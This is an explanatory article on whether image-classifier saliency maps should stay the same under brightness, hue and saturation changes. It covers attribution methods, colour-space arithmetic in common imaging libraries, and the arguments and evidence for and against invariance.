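# Should an image explanation change when the brightness, hue or saturation changes?

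## Saliency maps and what they claim about a classifier

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image for its importance to a model's output. Researchers use these maps to explain image classifiers, which assign an image one label from a fixed list, and usually display them as heatmaps over the image. An attribution method is a procedure that computes the map from a model and an image. Christoph Molnar's online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for the map, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

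A classifier might label a photograph "dog" both before and after someone brightens it, while its saliency map shifts from the dog's muzzle to a patch of lawn. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) show a related case in *COSE*, where they equalise a photograph of a dog, which spreads its pixel intensities more evenly over the available range. One attribution method, Grad-CAM, keeps marking the dog's nose, while the maps from the other methods fare worse. Even an edit too slight to see can have this effect. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small perturbation that would disturb a map most, a deliberate worst case, unlike the changes in lighting that happen all the time. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the classifier gave that breed a probability of 0.7308 in one version and 0.7307 in the other, yet the two maps differed markedly.

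Changes in a saliency map matter to anyone who uses it to check a model. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2020) describes how users trust a prediction more when the map marks the pixels they expect. In its example, the label is "Fish", and blurring the photograph moves the map from the fish to the man in the picture. A user who sees that map may reject a correct answer. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) conclude more generally that the map should stay on the same part of the object if an edit doesn't change the class, and they don't trust methods that fail this test.

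When a saliency map changes with an image's brightness, hue or saturation, the classifier may have reached the same label from different evidence, in which case the new map is correct. Or the classifier may have used the same evidence, and the attribution method may have produced the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that no empirical test they could think of distinguished faults in the model from faults in the method, or either from side effects of altering the image. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the alteration changes the correct label, the model's output, or the evidence the model uses. Knowing that a dog in brighter light is still a dog answers only the question about the label.

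### From pixels to class scores

A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. A black pixel has zero in all three. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. A colour change, such as a shift in brightness, hue or saturation, alters these numbers but doesn't move anything in the picture.

From the numbers, written together as $x$, the classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The top class is the one with the highest score, $\operatorname{argmax}_c S_c(x)$ in the notation of *SmoothGrad* (2017). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

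$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

With scores of 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for cat, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If brightening the photograph lowers the dog score to 3.5, the dog probability drops to about 0.59. The edit is still prediction-preserving, meaning that the top class has not changed. Adding 2 to every score, on the other hand, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Whether "the output" changed therefore depends on whether one looks at the top class, the scores or the probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes its maps from the score. Related work in the same paper avoids the probability because it can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

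Most attribution methods start from a gradient. The gradient of the score, $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when one number $x_i$ in the image changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If it equals 0.5, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Backpropagation computes this rate for every number in the image in a single backward pass through the network. For a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the gradient is the weights $w$ and is the same for every image. Simonyan and colleagues point out that a deep network behaves like a linear model only near a given image, so its gradient depends on the image. The gradient can therefore differ between an image and a brightened copy.

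### The attribution methods

Below, $S$ is the score of the class being explained, and $R_i$ is the importance a method gives to the channel value $x_i$.

The Gradients method uses the gradient itself, $R_i = \partial S/\partial x_i$, often without its sign. It measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score.

Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, $R_i = x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, so the map depends directly on the pixel value. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

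Gradients and Input×Gradient can both miss evidence where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input no importance, although it is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures importance against a baseline, a reference image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal. For object recognition they use a black image. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image:

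$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, this gives the input an importance of 1. In general, the values $R_i$ add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

GradientSHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses random sampling. It draws a random baseline $x'$ from a chosen set and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from $x'$ to the image $x$, then averages $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial S(x' + \alpha(x-x'))/\partial x_i$ over many draws. Common implementations also add noise to the image. The name refers to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. When the only baseline is a black image, as in the tests in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy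 and Gajjar, 2026), GradientSHAP is close to a noisy estimate of Integrated Gradients.

Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues' *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), change the backward pass through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. As a result, neither method returns the true gradient of the score. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU if $z$ was positive on the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores $z$ and passes the signal back if the signal itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, requires both $z$ and the signal to be positive. For example, if $z$ was negative and the backward signal is +2,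 Deconvolution passes back 2 and the other two methods pass back nothing. If $z$ was positive and the signal is −2, only ordinary backpropagation passes it back.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. If $z_{ji}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} z_{ji'}}\, r_j$$

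If a unit has relevance 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns relevance 4 and 2 to the corresponding inputs. Total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, which *Robust Explainability* (2021) calls the conservation property. The ε-LRP variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory.

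LRP is a family of rules, and the choice of rule matters. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that ε-LRP is equivalent to Input×Gradient in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Tětková and Hansen instead test composites, which apply different rules at different depths. Their EpsilonPlusFlat composite uses the ε rule in the last, densely connected layers. In the convolutional layers it follows only positive contributions, and at the first layer it spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, whatever their values. Results for such a composite are therefore weak evidence about Input×Gradient, despite the equivalence for ε-LRP.

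All the methods so far work at pixel level and give a number to every channel of every pixel. Grad-CAM works on coarse regions. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, each a small grid recording how strongly one learned filter responds at each place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes three steps: compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, average that gradient over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and form

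$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The maximum discards places that count against the class. In the networks that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar discuss, the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. Software then enlarges the result to full size, smoothing between cells.

LIME also works on regions, and it needs no gradients. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels, blanks out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ is visible and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the importance assigned to the whole patch. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use settings that give about 100 patches per image, each with about 500 pixels. Neither Grad-CAM nor LIME can detect when importance shifts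 from one pixel to its neighbour within a region, so any comparison of either method with a gradient map partly reflects their difference in resolution.

### Merging three channel scores into one

The pixel-level methods return three numbers per pixel, but a heatmap needs one, and researchers reduce the three in different ways. Shrikumar and colleagues add them with their signs, which *There and Back Again* (2020) likens to voting. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) considers the average of the absolute values, which ranks pixels just as their sum does, and notes that it tends to produce dense maps. *There and Back Again* also uses the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Shrikumar and colleagues mistakenly attribute this norm to Simonyan and colleagues, whose paper keeps the largest absolute value.

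The choice can reverse the ranking of two pixels. The table works this out for two invented ones.

| Merging rule | Pixel A: red 0.4, green −0.5, blue 0.2 | Pixel B: 0.2 in each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The signed sum makes B six times as important as A, while the other three rules make A more important. If a colour change flips the green value of pixel A from −0.5 to +0.5, the signed sum jumps from 0.10 to 1.10 and the other three results stay the same. The same method on the same pair of photographs can therefore look steady or unsteady depending on how the channels are combined, a step that many readers would take for a display setting. The signed sum has the advantage of preserving completeness and keeping evidence for a class distinct from evidence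 against it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar avoid the problem by leaving the channels separate and comparing all 150,528 values.

### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how similar the saliency maps of an image and its altered copy are. A common measure is the correlation between the two maps, which is 1 when their scores rise and fall together exactly. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar count only pairs in which the classifier gives both images the same top class, because an explanation always concerns a particular prediction. Methods that rely on random draws, such as LIME, can return different maps for the same unedited photograph, which limits how stable their maps can be.

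Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. The mammography audit *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) defines it as whether the map marks the pixels the classifier uses. The usual tests remove pixels and measure how the output changes. Tětková and Hansen black out the highest-scoring pixels first, up to a fifth of the image, and measure how far the probability of the class falls. The mammography audit replaces removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, and compares removing the most salient pixels first with removing the least salient first. If a map is uninformative, the order makes no difference. Sundararajan and colleagues fairly object that in any removal test, the score may fall just because the network never saw such damaged images in training.

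Stability and faithfulness do not guarantee each other. A procedure that drew the same bright disc in the centre of every photograph would be perfectly stable but would give no information about the classifier. A faithful map should change if the classifier switches to other evidence. The terms used in the literature can obscure this distinction. Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful when it resembles the map of the unedited photograph, which is stability in the terms used here.

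### Invariant and equivariant maps

Stability also requires a definition of "the same map" after an edit. Rotating the picture of the dog by 15 degrees moves the muzzle, so a map that still marked the old position would now mark background. The map should instead rotate with the picture. A map that does so is equivariant, meaning $e(t(x)) = t(e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $t$ is the edit. A map that stays exactly as it was is invariant, meaning $e(t(x)) = e(x)$.

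Tětková and Hansen expect a saliency map to move with the image under rotation, translation and scaling (equivariance), and to stay the same when brightness, hue or saturation changes (invariance), because these changes leave every part of the pictured object in place. Colour changes are also simpler to test, since the maps from before and after the change already line up pixel for pixel. To score a rotation, they have to rotate the original map as well, fill the empty corners of the image with black, and compare only the area that both versions share.

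The same terms apply to the classifier. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, call a model invariant if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every image and every edit in a given set, and they ask for well-behaved maps only from such models. Even then the maps can fail. In one of their examples, an invariant model gives a T-shirt and its transformed copy exactly the same probability, but the GradientSHAP map changes. Model invariance is a far stronger condition than the one in the brightened photograph of the dog, where we know only that one picture and one copy share a top class. The dog's probability may still have fallen from 0.87 to 0.59, and brightening another photograph may change its label.

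## What brightness, hue and saturation changes do to pixel values

One program might brighten the photograph of the dog by adding 30 to every pixel value, and another by multiplying every value by 1.5. These operations produce different images, so readers of a brightness experiment need to know which one the researchers used. The same is true of hue and saturation. One brownish orange pixel, with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 on the usual 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, is enough to show the differences.

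### Hue, saturation and three measures of brightness

The HSV colour model describes a pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the colour's distance from grey, and value is the size of the largest channel. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, part of the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, gives the formulas. If $M$ is the largest of the three channel values and $m$ the smallest, then

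$$V = M, \qquad S = \frac{M-m}{M}$$

$$H = \begin{cases} 60\,(G-B)/(M-m) & \text{if } M = R\\ 120 + 60\,(B-R)/(M-m) & \text{if } M = G\\ 240 + 60\,(R-G)/(M-m) & \text{if } M = B\end{cases}$$

A negative hue gets 360° added to it. A grey pixel has no hue because its three channels are equal, but OpenCV stores its hue as 0°, which is also the hue of red.

In the example pixel, $M$ is 200 and $m$ is 50. The value is 200, the saturation is 150/200 = 0.75, and the hue is 60 × 50/150 = 20°.

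The HLS model uses the same hue as HSV but replaces value with lightness, $L = (M+m)/2$, and defines saturation differently. With the channels rescaled to the range 0 to 1, saturation is $(M-m)/(M+m)$ for a lightness below 0.5 and $(M-m)/(2-M-m)$ otherwise. The example pixel has a lightness of 125, or 0.49 when rescaled, and a saturation of 0.6. Pure red and white both have the maximum value in HSV, but in HLS white has twice the lightness of pure red.

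A third measure of brightness is the grey value that software uses to turn a colour photograph into a black-and-white one:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. For the example pixel, $Y$ is about 124, so its brightness is 200, 125 or 124, depending on the measure.

### Adding and multiplying

An additive brightness change adds the same constant to all three channels. Adding 30 turns the example pixel into (230, 130, 80). The hue stays at 20° because the constant cancels out of every difference in the hue formula, but the saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.65, which makes the colour look more washed out.

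A multiplicative change multiplies all three channels by the same factor. With a factor of 1.15, the pixel becomes (230, 115, 57.5), which has the same value as the additive result but keeps the original hue and saturation. This is closer to what happens under a stronger lamp, since a surface reflects a fixed share of the light that reaches it. Multiplication also leaves black unchanged, whereas adding 30 turns it dark grey.

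In software, "add 30 to the brightness" can mean either operation. In YCrCb, a colour model that stores $Y$ and two colour differences, OpenCV's formulas for red, green and blue each include $Y$ with a weight of one, so adding 30 to $Y$ adds 30 to every channel. In HSV, adding 30 to the value while holding hue and saturation fixed multiplies every channel by the same factor, which is 230/200 for the example pixel. In HLS, adding 30 to the lightness of that pixel gives (215, 135, 95), which is neither a plain addition nor a multiplication.

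### Turning the hue and blending with grey

A hue change adds an angle to $H$ and leaves $S$ and $V$ unchanged. Adding 120° to the example pixel gives a hue of 140° and the colour (50, 200, 100), a green. This moves each of the three original values to another channel, so red now has the old blue value, green has the old red value, and blue has the old green value.

This swap has a simple geometric meaning. If each colour is a point in a cube whose axes are red, green and blue, the greys lie on the diagonal from black to white. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat a hue shift as a rotation of the cube's points about that grey axis. For an angle $\theta$, the new channel values are

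$$\begin{pmatrix} R'\\ G'\\ B'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} c+a & a-b & a+b\\ a+b & c+a & a-b\\ a-b & a+b & c+a\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} R\\ G\\ B\end{pmatrix}$$

where $c = \cos\theta$, $a = (1-c)/3$ and $b = \sin\theta/\sqrt{3}$. At 120° the matrix contains only zeros and ones and performs exactly the swap above.

At most other angles, the rotation and the HSV shift give different results. Turning the example pixel by 60° gives (133, 183, 33) by rotation and (150, 200, 50) in HSV, because the rotation preserves the sum of the channels, whereas the HSV shift preserves the largest and smallest channel values. A rotation can also move a pixel outside the RGB cube. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), turned by 60° becomes (170, 170, −85), and an 8-bit image cannot store a negative blue value. As Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge, such values have to be brought back into the cube, so the rotation only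 approximates real hue changes.

Neither version keeps the grey value fixed in general. The HSV shift of 120° raises $Y$ from 124 to 144 because it moves the large value from red to green. Even a classifier given only a black-and-white copy would therefore receive a different image after a hue change.

A saturation change moves a pixel towards grey or away from it. The common form blends the pixel with its own grey value, using a factor $f$:

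$$x' = f x + (1-f)\,Y$$

With $f = 0$ the pixel becomes grey, with $f = 1$ it stays the same, and with $f$ above 1 its colour becomes stronger. Multiplying $S$ by $f$ in HSV also blends the pixel with a grey, but one whose channels all equal $V$. Removing all colour from the example pixel gives (124, 124, 124) by the first method and (200, 200, 200) by the HSV method, which also makes the pixel much lighter.

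| Operation on (200, 100, 50) | Result | Hue | Saturation (HSV) | Value | Grey value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (200, 100, 50) | 20° | 0.75 | 200 | 124 |
| Add 30 to each channel | (230, 130, 80) | 20° | 0.65 | 230 | 154 |
| Multiply by 1.5, then clip | (255, 150, 75) | 25° | 0.71 | 255 | 173 |
| Add 120° to the hue in HSV | (50, 200, 100) | 140° | 0.75 | 200 | 144 |
| Blend half and half with grey | (162, 112, 87) | 20° | 0.46 | 162 | 124 |
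| Halve the saturation in HSV | (200, 150, 125) | 20° | 0.38 | 200 | 162 |

### Clipping

Multiplying the example pixel by 1.5 should give (300, 150, 75), but an 8-bit channel cannot hold more than 255. Most software clips the values, replacing any above 255 with 255 and any below 0 with 0. The result is (255, 150, 75), which has a hue of 25° instead of 20°. A strong brightness change therefore also changes the hue slightly, at least in the clipped pixels.

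Clipping also destroys information. Dividing (255, 150, 75) by 1.5 gives (170, 100, 50), which is not the original pixel. Any pixel with green 100, blue 50 and a red value of 170 or more becomes (255, 150, 75). If a bright patch of fur had faint reddish stripes in that range, the stripes would vanish, and no later edit could recover them. A classifier that relied on those stripes would have to use other features, even though nothing in the picture has moved.

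The mathematics of invariance usually assumes that the edits form a group, meaning that any two edits in a row have the same effect as a single edit in the set, and every edit has another that undoes it. Lengyel and colleagues, for example, define equivariance for the group of hue rotations by multiples of a fixed angle. Additions of a constant form a group only without clipping, and the same is true of multiplications by positive factors. Hue shifts in HSV never need clipping, because they keep each pixel's largest and smallest channel values. In exact arithmetic, a shift of −120° therefore undoes a shift of 120° for every pixel, but 8-bit numbers leave some rounding error, since OpenCV stores hue in steps of 2°.

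### What imgaug and torchvision compute

Tětková and Hansen make their colour changes with imgaug, a Python library for altering images. The three functions they use, AddToBrightness, AddToHue and AddToSaturation, convert the image to another colour model, add a number to one channel, and convert back, according to imgaug's *augmenters.color*.

AddToBrightness is the least uniform of the three. By default, imgaug picks one of six colour models at random for each image: YCrCb, HSV, HLS, Lab, Luv or YUV. A setting of +30 can therefore turn the example pixel into roughly (230, 130, 80) in one photograph and (230, 115, 58) in the next. In Lab and Luv, lightness depends on the cube root of the light intensity, so the same setting has a different effect again. An experimenter who wants the same operation on every image has to specify the colour model.

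AddToHue shifts hue in HSV. According to the imgaug documentation, its setting can range from −255 to 255, where 255 stands for a full turn. The code divides the setting by 255, multiplies it by 180 and drops the fraction, to match OpenCV's steps of 2°. A setting of 30 becomes 21 steps, or 42°, and a setting of 85 produces the 120° swap. The strongest change is near 128, halfway round the circle, and a setting of 255 returns every hue to where it started.

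AddToSaturation adds to the HSV saturation on a scale of 0 to 255 and clips the result. The example pixel starts at 191, so any setting of 64 or more gives it full saturation. Grey pixels have a stored hue of 0°, which is red, so adding saturation tints them red. A setting of 50 turns white, (255, 255, 255), into the pink (255, 205, 205). In a photograph with a white wall or an overcast sky, this adds colour to a large area that had none, which most people would not expect from a saturation control.

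The ColorJitter function in torchvision, the image package of the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, applies random colour changes. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* shows that its brightness and saturation operations differ from imgaug's. PyTorch changes brightness by multiplying pixel values and clipping the results, and it changes saturation using the blend with $Y$, which leaves grey pixels grey. Both libraries change hue with a shift in HSV, but they use different units. PyTorch's *adjust_hue* takes a fraction of the full circle between −0.5 and 0.5, so a third means 120°.

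According to PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, a brightness setting of 0.4 means that the function draws a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 at random. It does the same for saturation and contrast, and applies all the changes in random order. The order of the brightness and saturation changes affects the result only because values are clipped. Multiplying the example pixel by 1.5 and then blending it half and half with grey gives (213, 161, 123), while the reverse order gives (243, 168, 130).

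Kornia has a function that blends the image with its greyscale copy, as torchvision does, and a saturation function that expects an image in HSV. According to Quantargo's *icevision_ColorJitter*, a ColorJitter built on OpenCV gives slightly different results from torchvision's, partly because OpenCV and Pillow, the image library behind some of torchvision's functions, convert to HSV by different formulas. Two studies that both report "a saturation change of 50%" may therefore have tested different images, and any disagreement between them may come from that difference rather than from the saliency maps.

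Most networks receive normalised pixel values, $z = (p-\mu)/\sigma$, where $p$ is the pixel's channel value and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that channel's average and spread in the training images. Multiplying $p$ by 1.5 changes the network's input to $1.5z + 0.5\mu/\sigma$, which is a multiplication plus an addition. If each channel is normalised separately, a hue shift is also no longer a rotation about the grey axis. Lengyel and colleagues avoid this by using one average and one spread for all three channels, which did not affect performance in their experiments.

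### Contrast, equalisation, blur and noise

Researchers often call colour changes "photometric", as opposed to geometric changes such as rotation, but the word's meaning varies. RandomPhotometricDistort, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._color*, also changes the contrast and shuffles the channels. Some of these shuffles are hue shifts of 120° or 240°. Others swap just two channels, which no hue shift can do, because the swap reverses the order of the colours around the hue circle.

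With fixed settings, brightness, hue and saturation changes apply the same rule to every pixel. A pixel's new colour depends only on its old colour, so two pixels that had the same colour before still match afterwards.

In a contrast change, a pixel's new colour also depends on the rest of the photograph, because PyTorch blends every pixel with the average grey value of the whole image. With a factor of 1.5, the example pixel becomes (250, 100, 25) in a photograph whose average is 100, and (220, 70, 0) in one whose average is 160. Cropping out a bright sky would therefore change the dog's colours after the same contrast change.

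Daroya and colleagues applied histogram equalisation to their photograph of a dog. This edit also depends on the whole image, because it replaces each channel value according to the share of pixels that are as dark or darker. PyTorch equalises red, green and blue separately, so the edit can shift hues as well as brightness.

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. In PyTorch's sharpness function, each blurred pixel takes 5/13 of its colour from the original pixel and 1/13 from each of the eight pixels around it. This softens edges and fine texture, and spreads some of the dog's colour into the lawn. Added noise changes each pixel randomly and separately, so pixels that matched no longer do, and smooth areas gain texture. Blur and noise leave the dog in the same place, but they alter the local patterns that a convolutional network's filters respond to. How a saliency map changes under blur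 is therefore poor evidence of how it would change with brightness.

### Descriptors that ignore lighting

Computer-vision researchers wanted image representations unaffected by lighting long before they had saliency maps. *On Color and Symmetries for Data Efficient Deep Learning* (Lengyel, 2024) describes hand-designed image descriptors, such as SIFT, SURF and ORB, that tolerate some rotation and scaling. For lighting, researchers developed colour invariants, which are computed from pixel values but stay the same when the illumination, shadows or shading change. They derived these from physical models of how a lamp lights a surface, how much of each wavelength the surface reflects, and how a camera records the result. Depending on the model, an invariant can cancel the effects of the scene's geometry, glossy reflections, or the light's intensity or colour.

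A simple invariant divides each channel by the sum of all three. For the example pixel, this gives (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), and multiplying the pixel by any factor leaves these proportions unchanged as long as nothing clips. Adding 30 to each channel changes them to (0.52, 0.30, 0.18). Neither operation changes hue, but hue is undefined for greys and unreliable near them, where a difference of one or two units between channels can shift it by 180 degrees. Each invariant therefore holds only for a particular kind of lighting change, and it does so by discarding information. Lengyel and colleagues point out that a model that is invariant to colour can no longer use colour to tell objects apart.

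## The argument that the explanation should stay the same

If someone turns the hue of a photograph of a red apple by 120°, the copy shows a green apple with the same outline in the same place. The right label is still "apple", and many researchers conclude that the saliency map for that label should stay the same as well. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The colour change leaves the correct label as it was.
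2. It moves nothing in the image.
3. The model treats the original and the copy alike.
4. A correct saliency map shows which parts of the image the model used.
5. Therefore, a correct map is the same for both images.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the image, but a saliency map explains a model, so the conclusion depends mainly on premise 3. In that premise, "alike" can mean that the model gives both images the same top class, gives them the same probabilities, or reaches the same score from the same evidence. The conclusion follows only if the model uses the same evidence for both images.

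### Three versions of the argument

Tětková and Hansen base their argument on the true label, and a footnote excludes edits that would change it. They let the model's output change. They chose the range of each colour change so that, at one end, the probability of the correct class falls by at least 10% on average. To account for this, they divide their score for the stability of the explanation map by a similar score for the stability of the probability.

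Daroya and colleagues expect equivalent maps when the classifier gives an image and its altered copy the same class, and they expect the map to change when the class does. This rule does not depend on the true label, so it also covers wrong predictions. They also train their classifiers on the same kinds of edit, because they think it is hard to justify any expectation about the map for an image unlike those in the training data. A model that has seen such edits, they argue, should behave as it did in training.

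Crabbé and van der Schaar set the strictest conditions, since they consider only invariant models. The edits must also be symmetries, which they describe as transformations that leave the information in the data unchanged. They test translations, rotations, reflections and reorderings, but no colour changes.

| Study | What must stay the same | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tětková and Hansen | The correct label | The predicted class, its probability and the evidence |
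| Daroya and colleagues | The predicted class for this pair of images | The probability and the evidence |
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | The output for every image and every edit | The model's internal steps |

The argument from an unchanged label or prediction to an unchanged map needs a further assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the Prediction Assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It holds that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They found that many tests of explanations rely on it, mostly tests that try to discredit a method by finding two similar inputs with similar outputs but different explanations. They stated the assumption so that others could debate it, but did not defend it.

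### Labels that depend on colour

A hue shift from red to green changes the right answer for a classifier that reads traffic lights or sorts tomatoes by ripeness. Tětková and Hansen exclude such cases in a footnote, but others are less clear. If someone edits a photograph of a male northern cardinal, which is red, to make the bird blue, it is still a photograph of a cardinal, but a birdwatcher who saw only the edited version might name another species. The correct label depends on whether it should describe the bird that was photographed or the bird as it now appears.

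Daroya and colleagues adjust the brightness and colour of photographs of 200 bird species and 102 kinds of flower, many of which people tell apart partly by colour. They train classifiers on the edited photographs with the original labels, so the classifiers learn to assign labels according to the bird or flower photographed.

The conclusion can hold even when premise 1 is false because an edit changes the correct label. For example, a traffic-light classifier might ignore colour and label a light "red" whenever the top lamp is lit. If someone edits the top lamp to look green, the classifier still outputs "red", which is arguably now wrong. But it has used the same pixels in the same way, so its map should not change.

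Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness. An explanation of a wrong prediction should be as accurate as an explanation of a right one, and human labels reflect what people think the model should do. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. A map that stays on the apple after a hue shift is plausible, but it is faithful only if the model was using the apple.

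### Edges that disappear while nothing moves

Premise 2 is true by definition, but a colour change can still remove something the model was using. Clipping can erase the faint stripes in bright fur, and a hue shift can weaken an edge without any clipping.

Suppose an image shows a green spot, (100, 200, 100), on a grey background, (111, 111, 111). Their grey values, computed with the usual weights for red, green and blue, are about 159 and 111, so the spot has a clear outline even in a black-and-white copy. A hue shift of 120° turns the spot blue, (100, 100, 200), and leaves the background unchanged. The spot's grey value is now also about 111. A person can still see the spot by its colour, but a filter that responds only to differences in brightness no longer detects the outline. If the classifier depended on that filter, a correct map should stop marking the outline.

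### The same class with less confidence

A model can keep its top class and still respond to a colour change. Maples often appear in autumn colours in photographs and oaks in green, so *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports a test in which some tree photographs were recoloured by hand. In one group of five, two photographs changed from "oak" to "maple". The other three kept the label "oak", but the probability of "maple" rose in each. A test that compares only top classes would count those three as unaffected, although the colour of the leaves influenced the model.

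Some attribution methods cannot produce identical maps when the score changes. Integrated Gradients has the completeness property, which means its values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. If brightening a photograph lowers the dog score from 5 to 3.5 and the baseline stays the same, the values must add up to 1.5 less than before, so an unchanged map would be wrong. Correlation is a less strict way to compare the two maps, because it stays the same when every pixel's value falls by the same proportion.

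### How much image classifiers depend on colour

Whether premise 3 is realistic depends on how much classifiers use colour. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured this for a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 73.9% of the photographs correctly in colour and 62.4% in greyscale. Changing the hue lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Accuracy averaged 61.8% over ten evenly spaced hue angles, one of which leaves the photographs unaltered, and about 60.5% over the other nine.

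The dependence remained with a longer and more elaborate training recipe, which gave an accuracy of 75.9% on the original photographs and about 64% on the hue-shifted ones. It also remained when Kihara and colleagues taught a network to rely less on texture by training it on photographs repainted in random artistic styles. This doubled the network's tendency to go by shape when shape and texture conflict, from 0.21 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its average accuracy across the hue angles was only half a point higher, at 62.3%.

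Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found less dependence on colour. They compared classifiers with 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 broad categories and measured the share of accuracy each kept in greyscale. The table shows some of their results beside those for Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

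| Who or what classified the images | Categories | Accuracy in colour | Share of accuracy kept in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 1,000 | 73.9% | 84.5% |
| MobileNetV3 | 16 | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 16 | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| CLIP | 16 | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| People | 16 | 96.9% | 99.9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the images. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose easy photographs, which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and telling a bird from a boat takes less information than telling two kinds of finch apart.

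In medicine, colour matters more. When Burgert and colleagues removed it from five sets of medical images, accuracy fell substantially on every set except the chest X-rays, which had no colour to begin with. The other sets included skin lesions, blood cells, tissue samples and photographs of the retina. Models for aerial and satellite images also lost a notable share of their accuracy.

A network trained on ImageNet and then on flower photographs performed almost as well on greyscale images, while one trained only on the flowers was more sensitive to the loss of colour. The subject of the photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model uses colour.

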